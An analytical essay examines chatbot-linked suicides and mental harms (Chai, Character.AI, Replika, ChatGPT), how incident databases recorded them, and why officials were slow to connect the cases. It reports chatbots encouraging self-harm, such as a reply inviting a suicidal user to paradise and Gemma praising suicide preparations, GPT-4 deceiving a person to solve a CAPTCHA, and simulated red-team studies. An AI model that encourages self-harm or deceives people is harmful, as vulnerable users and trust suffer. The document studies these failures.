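An app that raised suicides by 10% would cause nine more deaths a year in this group, and the study would most likely miss the increase. Researchers would need to follow about 9 million users for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting it, although 1 million would be enough to make a doubling of suicides obvious.

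This assumes that researchers know the right number to compare with, which is the harder part. If the app attracts people whose risk is already 30% above average, the count will probably be high even if the app doesn't raise anyone's risk. Researchers would need a comparison group of similar people who didn't use it.

The companies could have addressed this problem with randomized tests, and Chai, at least, was already testing different versions of its chatbot on different groups of users. If a company assigns users to groups at random, the groups will be alike in loneliness, age and everything else, so a difference in deaths would point to the software. But a test lasting a few weeks on part of the user base would produce far too few deaths to compare, so researchers would have to measure something more common, such as hospital treatment for self-harm.

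Either study needs linked records. Someone would have to match each user's dates and hours of use, and the version of the chatbot, to a death register that gives the cause of death, and preferably to a medical history from before the person joined. The app companies were badly placed to do this. Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and users who gave a nickname would be hard to find in a death register. Users also lived in many countries, each with its own registers and rules on access. A regulator could have asked the companies in 2023 to start preparing such a study, but could not have expected results that year.

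### What a transcript can and cannot establish

Unlike a count, a transcript records what a chatbot wrote, so a single person's transcript can show that a product failed. If an app replies to a suicidal user with an invitation to paradise, one example proves that it can. Engineers can then try to reproduce the reply and fix it, as Chai began to do within days. A transcript also preserves the order of events, so a reader can see who first raised the subject of death and whether the chatbot's replies changed as the user got worse.

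It is harder to tell what effect the replies had. In the last exchange that La Libre printed, the Belgian man wrote that he had been suicidal once before, after the chatbot gave him a Bible verse that he considered a sign. This could mean that the chatbot had already pushed him towards suicide, or that he was finding signs in ordinary text because he had become intensely religious and may have been losing touch with reality.

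Psychiatrists face this problem with living patients too. Karthik Sarma of the University of California, San Francisco, described three possibilities to López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of an illness, like the many showers one of his patients takes when becoming manic. It may cause an illness in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it may make people already prone to the illness get sick sooner or more severely. All three remain possible for Sewell, but the Belgian man's crisis began long before he opened the app, which leaves only the first and third.

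When doctors suspect a drug reaction, they can sometimes stop the drug to see whether the symptom goes away, then restart it to see whether it comes back. A suicide allows no such test. The nearest thing in these cases is the five days Sewell spent without his phone. He was in distress during them, as someone cut off from something he depended on would be, but a depressed boy whose parents had just punished him might have felt much the same.

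The transcripts that reach the public are also a selected sample. Suppose 1,000 users tell a companion chatbot that they want to die, and it replies to 100 of them in a way that encourages suicide. Ten of the 1,000 later die by suicide. Even if the replies made no difference, one of those ten would, on average, have received an encouraging reply, and a newspaper would print that transcript. If five of the ten had received one, there would be much more reason to suspect that the replies contributed, though the users most determined to die might also have pushed the chatbot hardest for such replies. This comparison requires the conversations of the 990 who survived, which only the company has.

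The study by Moore and colleagues shows how much transcripts can establish without that comparison. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from their 19 participants, many of whom came from the support group The Human Line, and had a language model sort them into 28 categories. Two researchers then checked by hand the 81 messages the model had marked as suicidal, and kept 69. The chatbots acknowledged the user's pain after about two thirds of these messages. They discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 10%. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of violent thoughts that chatbots encouraged, a third in one place and 17% in another.

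These are the best published figures on how chatbots answered people who were coming to harm. They don't show how chatbots answer suicidal users in general, because everyone in the study had reported harm or had a family member who did. The researchers also had no diagnoses or health outcomes, and they describe their results as correlations. They recommend that companies share anonymised records of harmful events with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases that led to no reported harm, which would add some of the cases missing from this study.

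López González reports that the San Francisco psychiatrists and colleagues at Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their medical histories and treatment records. Researchers have mostly had to study chat logs and clinical records separately. But because all the participants will be patients with mental illness, the study can't show how often healthy users become ill.

### Frances and Ramos collect the reports

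By mid-2025 there were enough reports for researchers to start pooling them. That August, Psychiatric Times published one of the broadest collections, *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), by Frances, a professor emeritus of psychiatry at Duke University, and Ramos, a student at Johns Hopkins University. ("Iatrogenic" describes harm caused by treatment.) Their search ran from November 2024 to July 2025 and covered about 30 products. They searched research databases and the general and technology press for phrases such as "chatbot adverse events," then sorted their findings under headings including suicide, psychosis, violent impulses, sexual harassment and eating disorders.

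The review describes its findings as "necessarily anecdotal", because nobody had systematically monitored such harms. It is useful as a list of what might go wrong, and it covered Character.AI, Replika and ChatGPT together for an audience of psychiatrists. But of the three early episodes, it covers only the Florida lawsuit in full. It omits the Belgian death, and on Replika it includes the unwanted sexual messages but not the users' grief. The search dates don't fully explain these omissions, since the review cites several articles from 2023.

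One of those is the BBC's report on Chail. Frances and Ramos write that "someone stress tested Replika" by expressing an intent to kill the Queen. They mistook a real crime, which had put Chail in Broadmoor, for a test. The mistake matters because the review mixes real harm with tests throughout, and anyone counting cases has to separate them. Its list of products also includes BetterHelp and Amwell, which mainly connect patients with human clinicians.

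The pair published a shorter version in Psychiatric Times that October, *Preliminary Report on Dangers of AI Chatbots* (2025), which the journal labelled a commentary. It omits the section on violent impulses, which contained the error about Chail. In both versions, they argue for regulating chatbots like medicines, with testing before release and continuous monitoring afterwards. That monitoring would produce the counts the review lacked, and the case for it doesn't depend on every anecdote being accurate.

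Researchers at King's College London and their colleagues examined a narrower set of cases, 17 reports of psychotic thinking, to work out which features of chatbots might drive it, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*.

### The MIT simulations

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to get more out of the reported cases by simulating variations of them. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, started with 18 cases, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 summarised what the chatbot had done in each case and what had followed. It then wrote five new scenarios per case for each of 24 kinds of user, who differed in age, gender and income:

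$$18 \times 24 \times 5 = 2{,}160 \text{ scenarios}$$

GPT-5 also wrote the user's messages, which grew more alarming in stages taken from clinical models of how each condition develops. The team sent these messages to four language models, and a smaller version of GPT-5 rated whether each reply made further harm more or less likely. Of the replies it rated, 53% improved the situation, 37% worsened it and 10% did neither.

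In the suicide scenarios, GPT-5 improved matters in 92% of its replies, while Euryale, a model adapted by hobbyists and widely used for companionship and roleplay, made matters worse in 59% of its replies. This suggests that the failures were not inevitable, and that a model popular for companionship could be much worse than a leading assistant. The results don't show how the apps of 2023 would have done, because the team tested the models without any persona text.

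The 18 cases on the list amount to only about 13 separate incidents. Chail appears twice, under homicide and psychosis. So does a Florida man whom police shot after he became convinced that OpenAI had killed his chatbot companion. (Frances and Ramos write that he had attacked his mother, but according to the MIT list it was his father.) Three other entries, about a Texas teenager or a lawsuit over chatbots and a boy's parents, appear to describe the same boy, A.F.'s son. Another entry is a test in which researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers.

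The categories also separate cases that arguably belong together. The Belgian man's death is listed under psychosis, although nobody has published a diagnosis, while Sewell's is under suicide and Adam Raine's under depression. The list includes a man who became depressed when his Grok companion went offline for three days, but not the Replika users of February 2023. A study organised this way can't show whether the early cases formed one class, because the researchers chose the classes before they began.

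The researchers used GPT-5 or its smaller version at almost every stage, and GPT-5 also scored best. They acknowledge a possible bias towards OpenAI's models, but think the other models did badly enough for the gaps to be real. A co-author with a background in psychology checked a random sample of the material. Another co-author, Pat Pataranutaporn, described the approach as a first step in the absence of better data, according to Wong's Atlantic article *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis*.

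A more serious limitation is that the simulated users could not react to the chatbot. GPT-5 had written all their messages in advance, so the chatbot's replies could neither calm them nor make them worse. The study therefore provides little evidence about emotional dependence, which develops as the user and chatbot respond to each other.

The study by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues is more informative about the narrow grouping. They used software to sort the 51,693 harmful replies into 15 groups by similarity. The largest group contained 11,430 replies that played down the user's distress, while only 431 replies fell into the group that treated thoughts of departure and finality as normal. In one suicide scenario, a user described setting up automatic bill payments, writing down passwords and leaving documents in a folder for a niece, and Google's Gemma model called this "a very practical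 thing to do". A safety test that checked only whether chatbots agreed with an explicit wish to die would have missed that reply.

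## Why the cases were kept apart

Vice and De Standaard compared Replika's users with the Belgian man within about a week of La Libre's story. Two US senators wrote to the companies behind all three apps on 2 April 2025, 736 days after the story. At least six explanations could account for the gap. Several may be true at once, but they imply different answers about who should have connected the cases and when, so the dates can help distinguish them.

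### Different subjects

Replika's removal of erotic roleplay was reported as a story about sex and data protection, the Belgian man's death as one about climate anxiety and ChatGPT, and Sewell Setzer's death as one about child safety. If these different subjects kept people from connecting the cases, people should have connected cases on the same subject sooner than cases on different ones.

The AI Incident Database is a public archive whose editors gather news reports about an event into a single entry. It has separate entries for Replika's users (*Incident 474*), the Belgian man (*Incident 505*) and Sewell (*Incident 826*).

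| | Replika users | Belgian man | Sewell Setzer III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the incident | 3 February 2023 | 27 March 2023 | 28 February 2024 |
| Reports attached | 1 | 7 | 38 |
| Editor | Khoa Lam | Sean McGregor | Daniel Atherton |
| "Similar" incident the editors chose | Errors in articles that CNET had an AI write | GPT-4 posing as a blind person so that someone would solve a CAPTCHA for it | Character.AI chatbots exposing an 11-year-old to sexual and violent content |
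| Label that software added | Overreliance and unsafe use | Overreliance and unsafe use | Overreliance and unsafe use |
| Cause, according to the software | Human, intentional | AI, unintentional | AI, unintentional |

The entries seem to be numbered in the order editors created them, so the Replika entry probably existed when McGregor wrote the Belgian one. The editors linked the Belgian death to GPT-4's trick with the CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. They give no reason, but in both events a language model had influenced a person, a sensible similarity to notice in March 2023. Sewell's entry is linked to another child on the same app, as the explanation predicts.

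The label that all three cases now share was probably added later. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes two other classification schemes as the most prominent. Editors had applied them to only 214 and 188 of more than 750 incidents, so a search by category under either scheme would have missed most of the archive.

Replika's own troubles are scattered too. The AI Incident Database's *Replika* page lists six entries:

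- users who abused their companions (8 reports);
- companions that sexually harassed users (7);
- the privacy problems that Mozilla found (5);
- Jaswant Singh Chail's plan to kill the Queen (2);
- the Italian order (1);
- the distress of February 2023 (1).

There are eight times as many reports of people being cruel to chatbots as of people grieving the loss of one. According to the AI Incident Database's *Chai* page, Chai and Replika share only one entry, which is about privacy.

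#### The variant rule

The database's rule for grouping incidents could not have joined these cases, because they involved different AI systems. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defined a "variant" as an incident with the same causes as a known one, similar harms and the same AI system. In the paper's example, if facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints misidentified many Palestinians, editors could write up the first case and list the others beneath it, since writing a full entry for each would overwhelm them. A second death on Chai could have been listed under the first, as something like AIID:505.1, but a death on Character.AI could not, however similar the conversations were.

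The rule was meant to save labour, not to find a failure that several companies had in common. In a blog post on 9 December 2022, McGregor and colleagues predicted that generative models would soon make the curve of incidents "become vertical".

But it can't be the whole reason for the separate entries. The AI Incident Database also has a separate entry for A.F.'s son in Texas, who used the same app as Sewell, and that entry cross-references Sewell's. The current *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) allows separate entries when a merger would hide distinct people or responses. It also lets editors link incidents on different systems as "related". Separate entries are also better for counting. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which pools several databases, uses software that keeps records apart when a match is doubtful, because "a wrong merge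 erases an incident".

#### The OECD monitor

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, announced its own AI incident monitor in the same week as its paper on defining AI incidents, dated 27 October 2023 (OECD, 2023). Both of the 2023 episodes were over by then.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor now has records of both cases, *Emotional Harm After Replika AI Chatbot Removes Intimate Features* and *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice*. It classes the first as psychological harm and the second as both psychological harm and death. These labels aren't evidence of how anyone saw the cases in 2023, because language models are annotating the records from before November 2024 retrospectively, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

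The OECD has at least two records of Sewell's death, *AI Companions Linked to Teen's Suicide Raise Mental Health Concerns* (2024) and *14-Year-Old’s Suicide Linked to Character.AI Chatbot* (2024). The software adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to become a new event, which probably explains the duplicate.

#### Articles about the pattern

Both databases also filed some articles under a single case even though the articles had already connected several. In 2024 The Washington Post published "AI friendships claim to cure loneliness. Some are ending in suicide.", and editors of the AI Incident Database attached the article to Sewell's entry. The OECD software did the same with an Infobae article of 6 December 2024, which had the same headline in Spanish, named Character.AI, Replika and Chai, and reported suicides. De Standaard's test of a new Chai character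 is in the Belgian man's entry, although the test showed what the app might write to anyone.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists "pattern-explanation stories" among the reports that get through the filters without describing a single incident. These articles make incidents harder to count, but they were the most useful articles in the archive for someone looking for a class of failure.

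The record supports this explanation fairly well, with one large reservation. The database entries are better evidence of how people classified the cases than of why governments did not act, because the editors worked from news reports and there is no sign that officials consulted either database about companion chatbots. Reporters at Vice and De Standaard moved easily from one subject to another.

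### One careless company

If people thought the problem was specific to Chai, their concern should have faded once Chai added its notice about suicide, then returned when another company had a similar case.

Some of the reaction in 2023 blamed particular developers. On an online forum about AI risk, one commenter responded to a translation of De Standaard's article by writing that OpenAI's standard techniques were enough to stop ChatGPT from encouraging suicide, and blamed EleutherAI and Chai for releasing models without them. Another said such an outcome was predictable for a company that optimised for engagement, and pointed out that Chai's LinkedIn profile seemed to make fun of AI safety.

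The comment about OpenAI was reasonable at the time and largely right for short conversations. But the Belgian man had talked to Eliza for six weeks, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Few people outside the companies could have tested for this in early 2023.

The correction about ChatGPT may have encouraged this view. The first reports linked the death to the most famous AI product in the world, while the corrected ones linked it to a small company that most readers had never heard of. Readers may have concluded that the case mattered less, though this is an inference. The correction also did not reach everyone. The OECD record still describes Eliza as powered by GPT-J in one paragraph and as "ChatGPT-based" in the next. PC Gamer had made a similar claim about Replika, an app five years older than ChatGPT.

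Many people blamed something much larger than Chai. Another forum commenter argued that any chatbot that could write like a person could do what people do, including making someone fall in love or persuading them to die. Document Journal used the death to introduce the question of whether American law would protect OpenAI, Microsoft and Google from liability for what their models write. Marcus and the Belgian academics also drew general conclusions.

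Chail's conversations with Replika became public during his court hearings in 2023. They should have ended the idea that the Chai app was a special case, but no official is known to have reconsidered the Belgian death because of them.

### Attention elsewhere

The open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training appeared in the same week as La Libre's report. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than a thousand others signed it. Document Journal presented the death as coming "in the wake of" the letter and devoted much of its article to GPT-4, the pace of releases and the benefits of AI in medicine. The article said little about companion apps as a type of product.

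Replika's users also faced ridicule. Al-Sibai's *Users Furious as AI Girlfriend App Suddenly Shuts Down Sexual Conversations* called them "AI wife guys", though it also mentioned that some said they felt suicidal. Another article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, attributed the app's unwanted sexual messages to "timeless human horniness". After the Belgian death, Marcus found some of the reaction on Twitter callous and hoped people would be more sensitive once they knew the facts.

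If a lack of attention kept the cases apart, coverage should have been thin in early 2023 and much heavier when officials began to connect them. The number of reports in the AI Incident Database rises from 1 to 7 to 38, and 35 of the 38 reports about Sewell date from 2024. The difference is large even though the counts are rough. They depend on what people submit, and Atherton and McGregor warn that English-language news is likely to be overrepresented.

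Competing news probably doesn't explain it. Garcia sued two weeks before an American presidential election, surely a bigger distraction than the pause letter, and her case still got far more coverage than the Belgian one. The letter may even have helped the Belgian story by giving editors outside Belgium a reason to run it.

Ridicule better explains the Replika case. Adults who complained about losing the sexual conversations they had paid for did not get the sympathy that a 14-year-old did. But few people would have mocked a father of two who had despaired about the climate, and no official connected his death with other companion apps either.

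### Nobody had to collect the cases

In September 2024, Paeth and colleagues wrote that no widely shared and successful practice existed for AI incidents. A year earlier, the OECD had described the problems as "known and reported ad hoc". By contrast, accidents in American aviation must be reported, and software security has a shared catalogue, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, which numbers each known flaw so that companies, researchers and governments can be sure they mean the same one.

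No one was collecting these cases, so, as one would expect, they surfaced by accident, through institutions with other purposes. Chail's case and the three deaths came to light through a prosecution, a relative's email and two lawsuits. The Italian authority dealt with data and the English court with a crime, and neither had reason to ask what had happened on Chai.

Some Replika users wrote on forums about wanting to die. Nobody knows whether any of them came to physical harm, because no one was responsible for finding out.

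However, no organization was collecting such cases in early 2025 either, when the senators connected them, so the lack of one can't by itself explain why the connection was made then and not earlier. Authorities also sometimes had the power to act. Belgium's economy ministry received a detailed complaint about Chai in June 2023, but no inquiry has come to light.

Anyone collecting these cases would also have struggled with them. Paeth and colleagues point out that attributing a harm to an AI system means judging whether the harm would have happened without it, which may be impossible to know. They expect important facts to be missing even where reporting is mandatory. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still treats whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many as an open question.

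A reporting rule that applied only to companies would probably have missed Juliana Peralta's death, because Character.AI had no way of knowing that an inactive user had died. Coroners, hospitals or the police would have had to ask about chatbots and pass on the answers. Booth (2026) notes in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that two newer laws, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, require reports only from developers, and only for the most serious incidents.

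### Too few public cases

The explanation that officials were waiting for more cases fits the dates better than any other. If it is right, officials should have begun to connect the cases soon after more became public. At the end of 2023 the public knew of one death, one attempted attack and the distress of Replika's users. Garcia sued in October 2024, Infobae published an article about all three apps on 6 December, and the Texas family sued on 9 December. The senators sent their letters 162 days after Garcia's lawsuit.

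But the new cases also differed in that they involved children in the United States and came with lawyers and long court documents. The senators wrote mostly about children. Two more deaths like the Belgian man's, in countries the American press covers less, might not have had the same effect. The number and kind of cases changed together, so the dates can't show which mattered more.

The small number of cases was a good reason not to announce that suicides had increased, but a weaker excuse for not testing other chatbots. Any consumer agency could have repeated De Standaard's test of Chai on Replika and Character.AI in April 2023 without knowing of another case.

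Research on the benefits explains much less. The study in which thirty students credited Replika with preventing a suicide attempt came out in January 2024, ten months after the Belgian story, so it can't explain why officials were quiet in 2023. Criticism also continued after the study was published. 404 Media reported on it and also quoted a user who said the app "really helped me with my depression" until the companion said it had dreamed of raping the user. There is no evidence that any official read the study and decided not to act.

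### More users and different models

The last explanation is that officials reacted to a growing problem. If so, more harm should have occurred in 2025 than in 2023, even counting cases discovered late, such as Juliana's death, and most of the increase should have come from products that had grown or changed.

Booth reports that AI incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, which makes the 2024 figure

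$$1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$$

times that of 2022. The first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that part of the rise reflected closer scrutiny by the media. But scrutiny of AI in general should have increased reports of every kind. In 2025 reports of misinformation and discrimination fell, while those about people's interactions with AI, including delusions, went up.

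That is some evidence of a real increase, but it isn't conclusive. Journalists could have shifted their attention to chatbots after the Raine lawsuit, and researchers had not fully validated the accuracy of the language model that did the sorting.

The archive's labels also make the change look bigger than it was. The AI Incident Database's *Chatbot users experiencing suicidal ideation* page lists four incidents, all from 2025 and all involving ChatGPT. It omits the Belgian man and Sewell, although both had told a chatbot about wanting to die. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to revisit old entries only in planned projects, which is sensible for a small staff. But a researcher who relied on this label would conclude that the problem began in 2025.

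The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253* is a single entry for the hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users who OpenAI estimates show signs of a crisis each week. Nobody has published an equivalent figure for 2023, so we can't tell from OpenAI's estimates how the number has changed since then.

Growth may well explain why officials extended their concern from companion apps to ChatGPT, but it can't explain why they had first connected the Chai and Character.AI deaths, which had both happened more than a year before the senators wrote on 2 April 2025. The senators wrote nine days before Adam Raine died and before OpenAI released its overly agreeable version of GPT-4o on 25 April. Most of the lawsuits over ChatGPT came in the autumn or later.

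### Hindsight and selection

All six explanations assume that there was a pattern to see in 2023. A sceptic could reply that people have picked three cases out of a great many AI scares because of what happened later. The database's numbering gives an idea of how many there were. About 350 entries separate Replika's users from Sewell, on subjects such as deepfakes, driverless cars and facial recognition. With 750 incidents to choose from, the number of possible sets of three is

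$$\frac{750 \times 749 \times 748}{3 \times 2 \times 1} \approx 70 \text{ million}$$

Some of those sets are bound to look alike to somebody who already knows what to look for.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiment on this problem in 1975. Participants read a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The war had four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Fischhoff told one group nothing about the ending and told each of the other groups that a different ending had occurred. He then asked everyone how likely each ending had been, given the account.

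Participants who thought they knew the ending rated it considerably more likely than the uninformed group did. The ending they had heard also affected which details of the account they judged important. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still overestimated its likelihood. This tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were is called hindsight bias.

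Anyone who reads La Libre's article today knows what happened later, as Fischhoff's informed groups did. The chatbot's promise of a life together in paradise stands out because Sewell's chatbot later asked him to come home. In March 2023, the man's climate anxiety, religious turn or two years of decline could just as easily have seemed the most important detail. The database's editors thought GPT-4's deception was the closest comparison, and readers at the time could not have known that it would turn out to be unimportant.

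Atherton and McGregor warn their editors about this bias and recommend keeping to the chronology to separate what people knew at each stage. By that standard, the sceptic is wrong to suggest that nobody could have seen a pattern. The open letter, Marcus's forecast of perhaps thousands more incidents and the complaint to the Belgian ministry all date from 2023, so knowledge of later deaths can't have influenced them.

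It can influence which warnings people remember, though. Judging the foresight of 2023 would require collecting all the warnings about AI from that spring and counting how many came true. Nobody seems to have done this, and Marcus's example suggests the result would be mixed. He ranked cybercrime above bad psychiatric advice. Booth reports that incidents with malicious users, particularly scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022, more than any other kind, so an official who spent 2023 on fraud instead of companion apps did not obviously choose badly.

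The observers also disagreed about what the pattern was. The academics warned about manipulation and Marcus about incompetent advice, while the complaint concerned an unsafe consumer product. The complaint comes closest to what legislators later acted on, but no one could have known in June 2023 which of the three would prove most useful.

The objection therefore shortens the delay that needs explaining from 736 days, if the pattern was visible from the second episode, to 162 days, if it became visible only with Sewell's case. A delay of 162 days is not slow for a legislature.

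### How well each explanation fits

No official is known to have publicly explained why the cases stayed separate, so any ranking of the possible reasons is inferred from dates and documents. The table lists these reasons from best to worst supported and shows which part of the story each can explain.

| Explanation | Little official action in 2023 | First connection, December 2024 to April 2025 | Extension to ChatGPT from August 2025 |
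|---|---|---|---|
| Too few public cases | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Nobody had to collect them | Yes | No, this had not changed | No |
| Different subjects | Partly | Partly, as the new cases both involved minors | No |
| More users and different models | No | Hardly | Yes |
| One careless company | Partly | Partly, as a second company faced lawsuits | No |
| Attention elsewhere | For a few weeks | No | No |

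The two main reasons are connected. There were few public cases partly because nobody was collecting them, and Juliana's death would have been the most important addition. If investigators had learned of it in November 2023, they would have had a child's transcripts from Character.AI more than three months before Sewell died, though whether they would have acted in time is speculation.

The difference in subjects ranks third among the explanations because the database entries fit its prediction well, but reporters got past it so easily that it can't have been much of an obstacle. Growth would rank first if the only question were why concern spread to ChatGPT. The last two explanations account for some people's reactions in the spring of 2023 but very little after that.

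The Belgian economy ministry's file on the June 2023 complaint could change this order of importance. If inspectors passed the complaint to the data protection authority, the different subjects mattered more than they now appear to. If they closed it because Chai had added a helpline notice, they treated the death as one company's mistake. If nobody opened it, the small number of public cases would be a much weaker excuse, because the ministry had the power and a reason to investigate.
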